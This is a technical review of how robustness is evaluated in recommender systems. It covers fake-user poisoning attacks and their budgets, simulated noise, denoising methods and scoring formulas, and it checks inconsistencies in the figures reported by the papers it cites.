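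Part of this disagreement comes from how the papers measure an increase. When RevAdv attacked WRMF in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, it raised HR@20 by 2.36 percentage points for popular films and only 0.23 for unpopular ones. But the unpopular films started from a much lower baseline, so their relative increase was larger (88% against 27%). *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* also defines "unpopular" more broadly, as the bottom 80% of items, whereas Huang and colleagues' Last.FM data limits it to artists with fewer than 12 interactions.

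The choice of victim model can reverse the ranking of attacks. Zeng and colleagues compared several attacks using data on Amazon's car products. With WRMF as the victim, RevAdv put the target in the top 50 for 92% of users, and a bandwagon attack did so for 38%. With LightGCN, the figures were 10% for RevAdv and 15% for the bandwagon attack. RevAdv normally uses WRMF as its surrogate, which may explain why it worked so well against that model.

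These figures need caution because Zeng and colleagues' main comparison has no row for uncorrupted data, so it doesn't show how often the targets would have appeared without an attack. The results for AUSH and the segment attack are also identical to four decimal places in all 21 combinations of dataset and victim model. The two attacks have different detection scores, so they didn't use the same profiles, and one column of results may be a copying error.

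### Attack budgets

The number of fake users varies even more than the methods. The table's counts for Huang et al. and Li et al. are calculated from the stated percentages.

| Test | Genuine users | Stated budget | Fake users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, MovieLens-100K | 943 | 5% (the largest tested) | 47 |
| Huang and colleagues, MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 5% | 302 |
| Zeng and colleagues, FilmTrust | 780 | 50 profiles (6.4%) | 50 |
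| Zeng and colleagues, Amazon car products | 2,928 | 50 profiles (1.7%) | 50 |
| Li and colleagues, MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 1% | 60 |
| Li and colleagues, MIND | 50,000 | 1% | 500 |
| Mao and colleagues, Amazon books | 21,965 | 0.1% and 0.05% | 10 and 5 |
| Mao and colleagues, MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 0.1% and 0.05% | 3 and 1 |

The figure of 500 for MIND may be wrong. Li and colleagues report that SemanticShield caught 98.33% of the fake users in two of the attacks on MIND. With 500 fake users, the nearest possible rates are 98.2% and 98.4%, but 59 out of 60 rounds to 98.33%. All of SemanticShield's detection rates fit a total of 60, which is 1% of the users in MovieLens-1M. The team may have used 60 fake users on every dataset, which would make the budget on MIND 0.12%, or they may have scored only 60 of the fake users.

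The same percentage also requires different amounts of work from the attacker on small and large datasets. Suppose a tester sets a budget of 1% of users and gives each fake user 40 interactions. On MovieLens-100K, that is 9 accounts and 360 interactions, which one person could enter by hand. On a platform with a million users, it is 10,000 accounts and 400,000 interactions, and the attacker would have to get all of those accounts past the platform's registration checks. If the tester fixes the number of accounts instead, their share of users varies with the size of the dataset. Fifty accounts are 5.3% of the users in MovieLens-100K but 0.005% of a million.

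Mao and colleagues argue that controlling 1% of a large platform's users is unrealistic, and they designed IndirectAD to work with far fewer. The attack uses a second item, the trigger, which is easier to promote than the target item. The fake users interact with both items, so the recommender learns to associate them, and the target benefits as the trigger is recommended more widely. The table shows the target item's HR@20 when WRMF is the recommender under attack. Each budget has its own run without an attack.

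| Dataset | No attack | IndirectAD at 0.1% | No attack | IndirectAD at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 0% | 1.14% | 0% | 0.38% |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 0.01% | 0.73% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Steam (video games) | 0% | 0.83% | 0% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens-1M | 5.36% | 6.51% | 5.82% | 6.20% |

The results for books involve few people, however dramatic they look. Every score for that dataset in the main comparison is a multiple of 1/1,050, so the attack probably targeted 1,050 users. If so, a score of 1.14% means that 10 fake accounts reached 12 people, and 0.38% means that 5 reached 4. The targeted users also had similar tastes. When the team chose target users at random, the score at the 0.1% budget fell from 1.14% to 0.40%.

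On MovieLens-1M, the scores without an attack differ between the two runs by 0.47 percentage points for WRMF and 0.63 for Mult-VAE, another victim model. Neither run had any fake users, so the budget can't have caused the differences. Across the three victim models and two budgets, the attack added between 0.21 and 1.16 points, usually about 0.4. Much of the attack's apparent effect could therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

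The books data also make the attack easier. Both attacks have a stated budget of 0.1%, which is 10 fake users for the books data and 3 for MovieLens-1M. An average book has about 8 genuine interactions, so 10 fake users who all click on it more than double the total. An average film in MovieLens-1M has 233, so 3 fake users add about 1%. Mao and colleagues calculate the 0.1% from half of the users, because they keep the other half from the attacker. If the victim model trains on everyone, the true share is about 0.05%.

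IndirectAD's advantage over the rival attack is also unstable. In one table, for books with WRMF and randomly chosen target users at the 0.1% budget, the rival scores 0% and IndirectAD 0.40%. In a later table with apparently the same settings, they score 0.31% and 0.74%. At the 0.05% budget in the later table, the rival scores 0.15% and IndirectAD 0.19%, with overlapping error bars. The results support the claim that a few accounts can promote an obscure item on a sparse dataset, but they are weaker evidence of how much the trigger contributes. Mao and colleagues warn against treating the results as direct evidence about large commercial platforms, which also check for bots and fraudulent accounts.

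### Simple attacks compared with no attack

An experiment can only show a defence's value if the attack does some damage. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* lets readers check the damage because it reports scores for uncorrupted data, with error bars from ten runs. The number of fake users is 1% of the number of genuine ones, and each has as many interactions as an average user. The "popular" attack fills a tenth of each fake profile with popular items and the rest with random ones, much like Huang and colleagues' bandwagon attack. The table gives the target HR@20 for LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, Gowalla (which records visits to places) and Amazon-book.

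| Attack | MovieLens-1M | Gowalla | Amazon-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17% ± 0.7 | 0.99% ± 0.06 | 0.158% ± 0.003 |
| Random | 4.16% ± 0.4 | 1.15% ± 0.09 | 0.159% ± 0.003 |
| Popular | 4.18% ± 0.2 | 1.32% ± 0.04 | 0.160% ± 0.004 |
| RevAdv | 4.91% ± 0.3 | 1.65% ± 0.04 | 0.170% ± 0.002 |
| RevAdv with SharpAP | 6.42% ± 0.2 | 2.13% ± 0.01 | 0.188% ± 0.001 |

On MovieLens-1M, neither simple attack had a visible effect on LightGCN, and even RevAdv's error bars overlap with those for uncorrupted data. A defence tested there against the simple attacks would have scored well whatever it did, because there was no visible effect to prevent. On Gowalla, the popular attack raised the hit rate by a third, well outside the error bars.

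The pattern also depends on the victim model. On Amazon-book, the popular attack barely affected LightGCN but raised the result for SimGCL, another graph-based model, from 0.162% to 0.198%. On MovieLens-1M, the popular attack had an effect clearly larger than the error bars on only one of the five victim models, SimGCL.

Sparsity alone doesn't explain these differences. Amazon-book is the sparsest of the three datasets, but RevAdv increased the hit rate by only 8% there, compared with 67% on Gowalla. Amazon-book is also the largest and has the fewest users per item, and Deldjoo and colleagues found that both properties weaken attacks.

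Each of the ten runs used different target items, so the error bars include differences between easy and hard targets. These differences may hide small effects of the attacks. A tester could look for such effects by comparing each item's hit rate before and after the attack, instead of comparing two averages.

Some of the variation doesn't appear in the error bars. SimGCL's score on uncorrupted MovieLens-1M is 1.52% in one table and 2.42% in another. The different surrogate used in the second table can't explain this, because a surrogate only affects runs with an attack, and the other four victim models have the same scores in both tables. The unexplained gap of 0.90 points is almost as large as the biggest increase any attack achieved against SimGCL in the first table (0.92 points).

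Simple attacks can work well with more fake users. When Huang and colleagues added 5% fake users to their Last.FM data, a random attack raised the target HR@10 from 0.24% to 2.16%, and their optimised attack raised it to 2.43%. It is therefore easier to show that an optimised attack is worth the effort with some datasets and numbers of fake users than with others.

Defences also look less effective against a stronger attack. PamaCF cut the target HR@50 by about nine-tenths in its own test on MIND. When *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* tested it against RevAdv with SharpAP, using LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, it cut the target HR@10 by only a sixth, from 2.59% to 2.16%. The two results aren't directly comparable, partly because the target films in the second test were random and some users would have been recommended them without any attack, which a defence can't prevent.

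### Attacks that use text

The attacks described so far consist of clicks or ratings, but fake users can also write reviews, and sellers can edit their product descriptions. The survey of attacks by Wang and colleagues describes two methods, TDP-CP and ARG, that change the text associated with items by adding, deleting or replacing words, or by writing new text. Language models make such attacks easier because they can write a different, plausible review for every fake account. A language model could also simulate the whole user, choosing products that suit an invented person and reviewing them in that person's voice.

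These attacks look the same as simpler ones in a dataset that contains only ratings. MovieLens has no reviews, so a fake user adds the same ratings to it whether their review is persuasive or nonsense. MIND has the text of the articles but nothing written by readers. Amazon and Yelp data include reviews, but the text can't affect the recommendations if the victim model is matrix factorization or LightGCN in its usual form, because neither takes text as input.

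The gap matters most for defences that analyse text, such as SemanticShield, which checks item titles and descriptions. Li and colleagues describe their simulated attacks as adding only interactions, and an attacker who picks articles at random is likely to produce an odd mixture. An attacker with a language model could choose articles that fit together, so SemanticShield's high detection rates may not hold for such an attack.

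Testing review-writing attacks would require review text in the base data and a victim model that learns from it. The tester would also have to decide how many reviews each fake user writes and whether the attacker can read the genuine ones first. Testing image-based attacks would similarly require product pictures in the base data and a recommender that uses them. Wang and colleagues describe two such attacks, PSMU and IPDGI, which generate altered product pictures that closely resemble the originals.

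## How natural noise is simulated

A tester who simulates an attack knows which interactions are fake, but nobody has a list of the interactions that are natural noise. If Eva opens film A by accident, the log shows the same 1 as if she had chosen it, and only Eva knows it was a mistake. A few researchers have measured such errors by asking people about their choices, but most tests of denoising use a substitute for real mistakes, and the choice of substitute affects which methods appear to work.

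### Where natural noise comes from

Some natural noise comes from slips, such as tapping the wrong video. People also click deliberately for reasons that have little to do with their tastes, such as an exaggerated headline, an item's position at the top of the page, or the need to buy something for a friend. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of online news by Lu and colleagues in which more than half of the clicks did not reflect what readers liked.

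New items may attract more of this noise than established ones. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation*, examined Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The top tenth of clickbait scores contained 37.7% more new videos than the bottom tenth. In a million viewing sessions, new videos also made up a 28.3% larger share of the last three positions than of the first three. People may scroll past a video in those last positions that they would have liked, and the recommender then treats the missing click as a lack of interest. Most denoising methods ignore this error and look only for bad clicks.

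### Asking people to rate things twice

Ratings are easier to check than clicks because a researcher can ask people to rate the same item again. In 2009, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver asked 118 people to rate the same 100 films on three occasions. The typical difference (root mean square) was between 0.557 and 0.8156 stars on a five-star scale, depending on which sets of ratings they compared. People were more consistent about films they loved or hated than about films they rated near the middle of the scale.

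Inconsistency of this kind limits how accurate a recommender can appear. Suppose each recorded rating is the person's true opinion plus a random error with standard deviation σ. A recommender that knew every true opinion would still miss the recorded ratings, and its root mean square error would be

barrier = √( average of σ² over all ratings )

Said and colleagues analysed this limit, known as the magic barrier, in 2012. They estimated it for Moviepilot, a German film site, by asking about 300 users to rate films again. A recommender that appears to beat the barrier is probably fitting the errors in the ratings. If two ratings of a film have independent errors with the same standard deviation, σ, the difference between the ratings has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The lowest figure in the 2009 study, 0.557, would then mean that a single rating is typically off by about 0.39 stars.

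These studies measured how consistently people use a rating scale, which is only part of the problem. Someone who bought a book as a gift might give it five stars both times, though the rating may not reflect their own taste. Researchers cannot ask someone to repeat an accidental click. The studies also provided no labels for the much larger datasets that researchers use to test denoising.

### Adding random interactions

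The simplest substitute for real mistakes is to pair users with random items and add these pairs to the training data. Zhang and colleagues added 10% noise in their survey's comparison, and Chen and colleagues tested noise levels from 20% to 80%. These percentages can be ambiguous. If 80% is a share of the original data, 44% of the final training set is noise. If it is a share of the final set, there are four random pairs for every original one.

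Random noise spreads simulated mistakes evenly across the catalogue. On the survey's version of MovieLens-1M, adding 10% noise means about 100,000 extra interactions, or 26 per film. A film with five genuine ratings would have about five times as much noise as real data, while one with 3,000 would gain less than 1%. Real users can only misclick on items that the site displays, and many sites display popular items far more often, so random noise probably damages obscure items too much and popular ones too little. It also leaves out clickbait and gifts, which don't produce random choices.

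The test by Chen and colleagues has a further difficulty. They scored it on new items, which recommenders rarely get right anyway, so there is little accuracy for added noise to reduce. Without added noise, LightGCN's Recall@20 for new items in Amazon's sports data was 0.19%, and their own method, DIF, raised it to 0.33%.

### Treating low ratings as mistakes

Another approach is to look for mistakes already in the data. Wang and colleagues trained recommenders on interactions without the ratings, then used the ratings to decide which interactions were noise. On Adressa, a Norwegian news dataset without ratings, they used reading time instead. The shares in the table are calculated from their counts.

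| Dataset | Rule for noise | Interactions | Share labelled as noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa | Reading time under 10 seconds | 419,491 | 59% |
| Yelp | Rating below 3 | 1,672,520 | 16% |
| Amazon-book | Rating below 3 | 2,714,021 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues assume that noisy interactions are a minority, since otherwise the data would be unsuitable for training a recommender. But under their own rule, noisy interactions are not a minority in the Adressa dataset.

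The rating threshold matters as much as the dataset. *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* (Zeng, Lu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same rule for Yelp and Amazon-book but counts every rating below 5 as noise on MovieLens-100K. This labels nearly four-fifths of the MovieLens ratings as noise, including every four-star rating. A threshold of 3 would label about 17%.

Low ratings have an advantage over random pairs because they come from real people's behaviour, but a low rating usually means the person was disappointed. Someone who gives a novel two stars probably chose it because it resembled books they had enjoyed, so the purchase still reflects their taste. People who open a page by accident rarely rate it, and a gift may get a high rating. Reading time has similar problems, since eight seconds is long enough to check a football score and a ten-minute visit may only mean that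 the reader left the page open.

There is some evidence that recommenders have difficulty distinguishing low-rated items from the rest. In *Proactive Dimension-Adaptive Denoising for Graph Collaborative Filtering via Representation Coherence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated the similarity between the user and item embeddings for each interaction in a MovieLens validation set. They then measured how much the distribution for ratings below 3 overlapped with that for higher ratings, on a scale from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.97 and 0.98 after training with two widely used denoising methods. The paper's own method, NDL, reduced it to 0.83, so the two distributions still mostly overlapped.

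Wang and colleagues also tested how much the low-rated items harm a recommender. They trained NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorization, with and without the interactions they had labelled as noise. Removing them raised Recall@20 from 30.8% to 40.4% on Adressa and from 2.65% to 2.93% on Amazon-book. However, they had filtered the test set by the same rule, so the filtered training data contained only the kind of interaction used in the test.

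### Simulating mistakes with a language model

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, use a language model to play the part of a user who makes mistakes. For each of about 1,000 users, the model reads the titles and descriptions of items in the user's history and writes a profile. A LightGCN recommender supplies a ranked list of candidates. The language model then chooses items that are not in the user's history, following one of five instructions:

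- click at random, as if by accident
- click out of passing curiosity
- click because of a catchy title or description
- click because the item is popular
- click because the item is near the top of the list

Li and colleagues also instruct the language model to generate near misses, such as a book on the right topic but in the wrong sub-genre. A separate noise detector scores these, and the language model receives a summary of the ones the detector failed to catch so it can produce harder examples in the next round. Li and colleagues then use the trained detector to remove suspicious interactions from the real data before training the final recommender.

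They also trained a version of the detector with random items in place of the five kinds of simulated mistake. The table gives Recall@10 for LightGCN.

| Dataset | No denoising | Detector trained with random items | Full ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBbook2014 | 21.42% | 19.63% | 25.12% |
| Book-Crossing | 6.67% | 5.37% | 10.84% |
| MovieLens-1M | 15.59% | 14.38% | 20.15% |

On all three datasets, the detector trained with random items made the recommendations worse than they were without denoising. This is a good reason to doubt that random interactions resemble the harmful ones in real data.

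The detector's score doesn't show that ANCHOR's simulated mistakes are realistic. The detector's training data labels every interaction from a user's real history as clean and every simulated one as noise, so any real mistakes in the history are mislabeled. The detector could also score well by learning which user–item pairs appear in the original data, without learning anything about mistakes. The ANCHOR paper guards against a similar shortcut, in which the detector remembers which users had noise added, but not against this one.

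Another weakness is that the candidates come from a recommender's list of items the user is likely to enjoy, so even a "random" misclick lands on a plausible choice, and some of the supposed mistakes may be things the user would have liked. The five kinds of behaviour do not include gifts or shared accounts. Li and colleagues report no comparison with mistakes that real people have identified. For their robustness test, they return to the usual method of injecting noisy interactions, at rates from 5% to 20%, and measure the accuracy of the recommendations rather than the share of noise the detector finds.

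### High loss as a sign of noise

Most denoising methods have no detector trained on labelled mistakes. They rely on the recommender's own training error, or loss. For a recorded interaction to which the model gives probability p, a common loss is

loss = −ln p

An interaction has a loss of 0.11 if the model assigns it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. Wang and colleagues found that short reads on Adressa had clearly higher losses than longer ones early in training. By the end, the difference had almost disappeared because the model had memorised both. A method based on loss therefore has to act before the model fits the noise.

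Wang and colleagues proposed two such methods, which later papers often use as baselines. Truncated cross-entropy (T-CE) ignores the recorded interactions with the highest losses. The share it ignores at training step t is

drop rate = min( αt, ε )

where α sets how quickly the share grows and ε is its maximum. The drop rate starts at zero because the losses mean little before the model has learned anything. Reweighted cross-entropy (R-CE) keeps every interaction but multiplies its loss by p^β. With β = 0.25, the likely interaction above has a weight of 0.97 and the unlikely one 0.56, so the suspicious interaction still has considerable influence.

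The five-film example shows what loss can and can't detect. The simple recommender gave Ben a score of 3 for film C and 0 for film E. If Ben opens film E by accident, the click doesn't fit the pattern and would have a high loss. Most random interactions are like this, which makes them relatively easy to find. But if Ben loves film E, his click would have the same high loss. If a misleading poster persuades him to watch film C and he hates it, the click fits the pattern and would have a low loss.

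T-CE makes many mistakes, even by its own labels. When Wang and colleagues applied it to GMF, another form of matrix factorization, on Amazon-book, it discarded nearly half of the low-rated purchases it was meant to catch, but only about 10% of the purchases it discarded were low-rated. Recall@50 still rose from 6.1% to 7.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the noise is worth the loss of clean data. Ignoring hard-to-fit purchases may instead help the model for reasons unrelated to noise, so better accuracy after denoising is weak evidence that a method has identified the noise.

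To improve on loss, NDL adds a second signal, coherence, which measures how closely an interaction matches the average of the user's past ones. The NDL paper suggests that coherence can catch low-rated interactions that loss failed to flag, because 22.4% of them had a coherence at or below the median. But half of all interactions do by definition, so the low-rated films that loss missed tended to be more typical of their users than the average film, as one would expect if people choose films they think they will like. Coherence still seems useful for accuracy, since removing it from NDL lowered Recall@5 on MovieLens-1M from 11.3% to 10.0%.

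### Rare tastes and new items

Loss-based methods can also discard genuine preferences. A recommender has few examples of a rare item to learn from, so even a sincere click on one may have a high loss. Zeng and colleagues found that, early in training on Yelp, well-rated visits to unpopular businesses could have higher losses than visits labelled as noise. They present this as an illustration, based on one snapshot of one model.

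They measure the effect with the ratio of training weight that popular and unpopular items receive:

ratio = (share of popular interactions × their average weight) / (share of unpopular interactions × their average weight)

Suppose 80% of interactions involve popular items. Without denoising, every interaction has a weight of 1, so the ratio of the total weight of popular interactions to that of unpopular ones is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If a denoising method gives popular interactions an average weight of 0.9 and unpopular ones 0.6, the ratio rises to 0.72 / 0.12 = 6. Zeng and colleagues prove that the ratio always rises when a method gives lower weights to interactions with higher losses and the losses of unpopular items are shifted upwards. They don't claim that every dataset meets these conditions.

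Zeng and colleagues' own method, PAD, applies denoising less strongly to unpopular items. If it halved the effect for unpopular items in this example, their average weight would be 0.8 and the ratio 4.5. PAD raised GMF's Recall@50 on Yelp from 8.57% to 9.71%, while T-CE raised it to 8.85%. With LightGCN, however, training without denoising matched or beat all seven denoising methods, including PAD, on every accuracy score for Yelp and Amazon-book. Recall@50 on Yelp was 12.15% without denoising, 11.40% with PAD and 9.89% with T-CE. They suggest that LightGCN already smooths out some noise by combining information from neighbouring users and items.

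The training loss also matters. When Bayesian personalized ranking replaced the usual loss, T-CE went from slightly improving GMF on Yelp to reducing its Recall@50 from 10.40% to 8.47%. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance, but that is less likely for a drop this large.

Chen and colleagues similarly argue that new items have high losses because the model has had little chance to learn about them. DIF finds established videos with similar content, predicts whether the user would like them, and uses the predictions to adjust the new video's label, so it doesn't rely on loss alone. The adjustment fades as the new video collects more interactions. This method assumes that people who like one video will like others with similar content. That assumption is least reliable for clickbait, whose content may not match its title.

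### Recommenders that use images and text

A method that finds random noise in one recommender may miss the same noise in another. In *Teach Me How to Denoise*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) added 10% random interactions to Amazon clothing and baby-product data. They trained LightGCN, which identifies items only by ID number, and BM3, which also uses product pictures and descriptions. In LightGCN, the random interactions tended to have lower scores than the original ones, so a loss-based method could use this difference to help identify the noise. In BM3, the two sets of scores almost completely overlapped.

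Li and colleagues suggest that a model that uses images can treat quite different kinds of products as similar, and that a misleading image can make a genuine choice look wrong. In either case, the score no longer separates random pairs from real ones. The result is particularly clear because random noise should be easy to detect.

The GUIDER paper also tested denoising on four datasets without adding noise, using five recommenders that draw on images or text. T-CE gave a lower Recall@20 than no denoising in all 20 combinations of dataset and recommender. The largest drop was on sports products, where recall for VBPR, an extension of matrix factorization that uses product images, fell from 8.56% to 4.86%. BOD, another denoising method, improved VBPR on all four datasets, and the paper's own method, GUIDER, improved every combination. GUIDER avoids the drop by denoising a LightGCN model first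 and then training the multimodal recommender to match its rankings.

### Noise in the validation and test sets

Researchers who clean the training data must also decide how to treat the data they use for scoring. The table shows how five recent or influential papers handle this and lists each paper by the method it introduced.

| Method | Noise rule | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
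| T-CE and R-CE | Rating below 3, or under 10 seconds | Not filtered | Filtered |
| PAD | Rating below 3, or below 5 on MovieLens | Not filtered | Filtered |
| NDL | Rating below 3 | Filtered | Filtered |
| GUIDER | None | Not filtered | Not filtered |
| ANCHOR | None | Not filtered | Not filtered |

An unfiltered test set counts unwanted items as correct answers, as with Eva's misclick. If 16% of the held-out Yelp visits ended in a low rating, a recommender that never suggested a place the user would dislike could find at most 84% of those visits. ANCHOR's test on MovieLens-1M counts even one-star films as correct answers.

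Filtering the test set removes these items, but the test then measures how well a recommender predicts items that people will rate highly, rather than how well it ignores accidental clicks. It also favours methods that suit the chosen threshold. Researchers can only filter this way when the data include ratings or reading times, and many services that rely on clicks have neither.

The validation set causes a subtler problem. Researchers use it to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so if it contains noise and the test set doesn't, they may choose a model that is good at predicting the noise. Zeng and colleagues try to reduce this mismatch by using only the 80% of validation interactions with the lowest losses. They describe this step as part of PAD, so if the rival methods used the full validation set, some of PAD's advantage may come from better model selection. Filtering the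 validation set by rating, as in the NDL paper, removes the mismatch but gives the tester information that denoising methods are supposed to work without.

These choices may help explain why the two papers report opposite effects for T-CE. It raises Recall@20 from 6.55% to 6.98% in the NDL paper but lowers Recall@50 from 12.15% to 9.89% in the PAD paper. Both papers use a version of Yelp with 45,548 users, 57,396 businesses and 1,672,520 interactions, and both train LightGCN with embeddings of 32 numbers and a learning rate of 0.001. However, they use different validation sets and list lengths, and neither paper tests which difference is responsible.

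Test data can also leak into training, which would make a method appear to remove noise very well even if it did not. Zeng and colleagues left one denoising method out of their comparison because earlier researchers had warned that its code might have this fault.

A live test avoids held-out clicks. Chen and colleagues ran DIF on Kuaishou for five days in January 2025. For new videos, views that passed a minimum length rose by 2.3% and short views fell by 2.0% compared with the existing system. The noise was real and did not have to be labelled, but viewing time is also implicit feedback, and a person can watch a video to the end without being glad they did.

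## How robustness is scored

After training the victim model on corrupted data, the tester has to express the damage as a number. Zhang and colleagues sort 29 papers by how they measure it. Twenty-six measure the change in an accuracy score or a target score, three compare the lists of recommendations (one paper does both), and one calculates an upper limit on the damage that corruption of a given size can do. Papers about detectors also report how many fake users the detectors caught. These scores measure different things, and published rankings of defences can reverse when a different score is used.

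### Prediction shift

The prediction shift compares a model's predicted scores before and after corruption:

prediction shift = average of ( s′(u,i) − s(u,i) )

The score for user u and item i is s(u,i) after training on the base data and s′(u,i) after training on the corrupted data. To measure how far the corruption moved the predictions, the tester can average the difference between the two scores over all users, either for one target item or for every item.

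A change in the predictions doesn't always change what people are recommended. In the five-film example, one fake account with films A, B and E raises film E's score for Ben from 0 to 2, but film C still leads with 3. A second fake account raises film E's score by the same amount, from 2 to 4, which puts it first and changes Ben's recommendation.

Prediction shift can also be misleading because its units depend on the model. Half a star means the same thing in any model that predicts star ratings, but a model trained with Bayesian personalized ranking learns only from the difference between two items' scores. Adding 10 to all of a user's scores in such a model would produce a prediction shift of 10 without changing the user's recommendation list.

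### Changes in accuracy

Most testers measure the effect on accuracy instead. If M is a score such as NDCG@k after training on the base data, and M′ is the same score after training on the corrupted data, then

relative change = |M′ − M| / M

If M is the value of a quality metric before the data is corrupted and M′ is its value after, the relative change is |M′ − M| / M. This measures how much the corruption affects recommendation quality. Some papers leave out the division and report |M′ − M|, so a fall in NDCG from 0.10 to 0.09 could be reported as either 10% or 0.01.

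The formula counts an improvement as instability because it doesn't account for the direction of the change. Suppose one model's NDCG rises from 0.40 to 0.44 after corruption and another's falls from 0.40 to 0.37. The first has a relative change of 10% and the second 7.5%, so the model that got worse appears more robust. The formal definition of robustness has the same problem because it also uses the absolute difference.

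This happened in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. When they added a bandwagon attack, the NDCG@20 of SASRec with a defence called LoRec rose from 6.52 to 6.72, while that of undefended SASRec fell from 6.50 to 6.34. (These figures are presumably percentages, since NDCG can't exceed 1.) The rise counts as a change of 3.07% and the fall as a change of 2.46%. A signed change would show which model had improved.

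Dividing by M causes a different problem, because a model that has learned very little has little performance to lose and can score as more robust than a better model. Suppose model P falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and model Q from 0.20 to 0.18. Q has the smaller relative change (10% against 20%), but P gives better recommendations both before and after the corruption.

In the survey's test with random misclicks, undefended matrix factorization fell from 4.57 to 3.55, a loss of 22.3%. With a defence called R1, which adds a penalty to the training error, it fell from 4.01 to 3.29, a loss of 18.0%. R1 therefore looks more robust by this score, although the undefended model gave users better recommendations on both datasets, so readers need M and M′ as well as the change between them.

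### Changes in the target's score

When an attacker promotes one item, the tester can measure how much more often that item is recommended:

change in target score = T′ − T

T is the target hit rate (HR) or target NDCG without the attack, and T′ is the same score with the attack. HR is the usual choice, used for 14 of the 17 attacks whose scores Cheng and colleagues list, sometimes alongside NDCG.

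Testers often choose unpopular targets, for which T is close to zero, and some then report T′ alone. This overstates the attack's effect on items that the system would have recommended anyway. In the LightGCN test on MovieLens-1M described earlier, the target films had an average HR@20 of 4.17% before any attack. Reporting only T′ would have counted all of those recommendations as effects of the attack.

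Using T′ alone can also reward a defence for hiding items. Suppose a film normally reaches 4% of users, an attack raises this to 7%, and a defence lowers it to 1%. The low T′ looks good, but the defence has cut the film's legitimate audience by three-quarters. The film's owner may have had nothing to do with the fake accounts, since the target in a test is only an item that somebody chose to promote.

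### Robustness improvement

Robustness improvement (RI) measures how much of an attack's effect a defence prevented, which a change in the target's score doesn't show. It compares the hit rate without an attack (H₀), with an attack and no defence (H_A), and with both (H_D).

RI = 1 − ( H_D − H₀ ) / ( H_A − H₀ )

An RI of 0 means the defence made no difference, and an RI of 1 means it restored the target's original hit rate. The formula also works for ordinary accuracy, because an attack that lowers accuracy makes both differences negative.

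Zhang and colleagues credit this score to *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021), a paper by Wu and colleagues on adversarial poisoning training, but give a different denominator, H_A − H_D, in their survey. The version above follows *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* (2022), by Wang, Lian and colleagues, which credits the same paper. Three of the four people who wrote the 2022 paper also worked on the 2021 one, so the survey's version is probably a misprint.

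Suppose an attack raises the target hit rate from 1% to 5%. The table shows the score each formula gives five possible defences.

| Hit rate with defence | RI | RI with the survey's denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 2% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4% | 0.25 | −2 |
| 5% | 0 | Undefined |

With the survey's denominator, a defence that prevents half of the damage scores 0, and one that prevents none has no score at all.

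Even the correct formula is unreliable when an attack has little effect, because the denominator is then close to zero. In the LightGCN test on MovieLens-1M, the "popular" attack raised the target hit rate by only 0.01 percentage points, from 4.17% to 4.18%. If the defended model scored 4.27% by chance, its RI would be −9, and if it scored 4.07%, its RI would be 11. Both hit rates are well within that test's error bars.

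RI works for any kind of defence. Triple Cooperative Defense, for example, trains three recommenders and, when two of them predict the same rating for a film, gives that rating to the third as extra training data. It doesn't remove or flag any users, so it has no detection rate, but a tester can still calculate its RI.

However, a defence can raise its RI by reducing accuracy. Wang, Lian and colleagues note that stronger perturbations in adversarial training improve robustness but make ordinary recommendations worse. They set the perturbation strength of the rival methods to 0.03 as a compromise. A different strength would have given those methods a different RI, so RI should be reported alongside accuracy.

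### Comparing the lists themselves

Accuracy can stay the same while the recommendations change. The survey gives an example with two users and lists of three items. Items 1 to 8 are relevant to the first user, and items 5 to 12 to the second. After the data is corrupted, the first user's list changes from (8, 9, 10) to (7, 8, 10), and the second user's from (1, 5, 6) to (1, 3, 6). Three of the six recommended items are relevant both before and after the change.

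The first user's list went from one relevant item to two, while the second user's went from two to one. The total is still three, so the average accuracy hasn't changed, although the second user's list is worse. If the items are in ranked order, the average NDCG@3 also stays the same, at 0.50.

Three other scores compare each user's new list with the old one. Top output checks whether the new first item was anywhere in the old list. Jaccard similarity measures how much the two lists overlap:

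Jaccard = number of items in both lists / number of items in either list

The first user's two lists share items 8 and 10, out of the four items that appear in at least one list (7, 8, 9 and 10), so the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The second user's lists share items 1 and 6 out of 1, 3, 5 and 6, which also gives 0.5.

Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, also takes order into account. It compares the first item of each list, then the first two, and so on, with less weight at each step:

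RBO@k = (1 − p) × sum over d = 1 to k of p^(d−1) × (items shared by the first d places) / d

The usual value of p is 0.9. For the first user, the shared fractions at depths 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1/2 and 2/3, so RBO@3 is 0.1 × (0 + 0.45 + 0.54) = 0.099. The second user kept the same first item, so the first fraction is 1 and the score is 0.199.

| Score | First user | Second user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
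| Relevant items, before and after | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| NDCG@3, before and after | 0.47, 0.77 | 0.53, 0.23 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Top output | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RBO@3 | 0.099 | 0.199 | 0.149 |

The RBO scores look very low partly because this formula can't reach 1 for a short list. Two identical lists score 0.271 if they have three items and 0.995 if they have 50. A paper that reports RBO should state the length of the lists and whether it divided the scores by the maximum possible for that length.

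Scores that compare recommendation lists before and after a disturbance can show much more change than accuracy does. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, random misclicks lowered SASRec's accuracy, measured by NDCG@20, by 16%. But its top output over lists of 50 was only 25%, meaning about three-quarters of users got a first recommendation that hadn't been in their old top 50.

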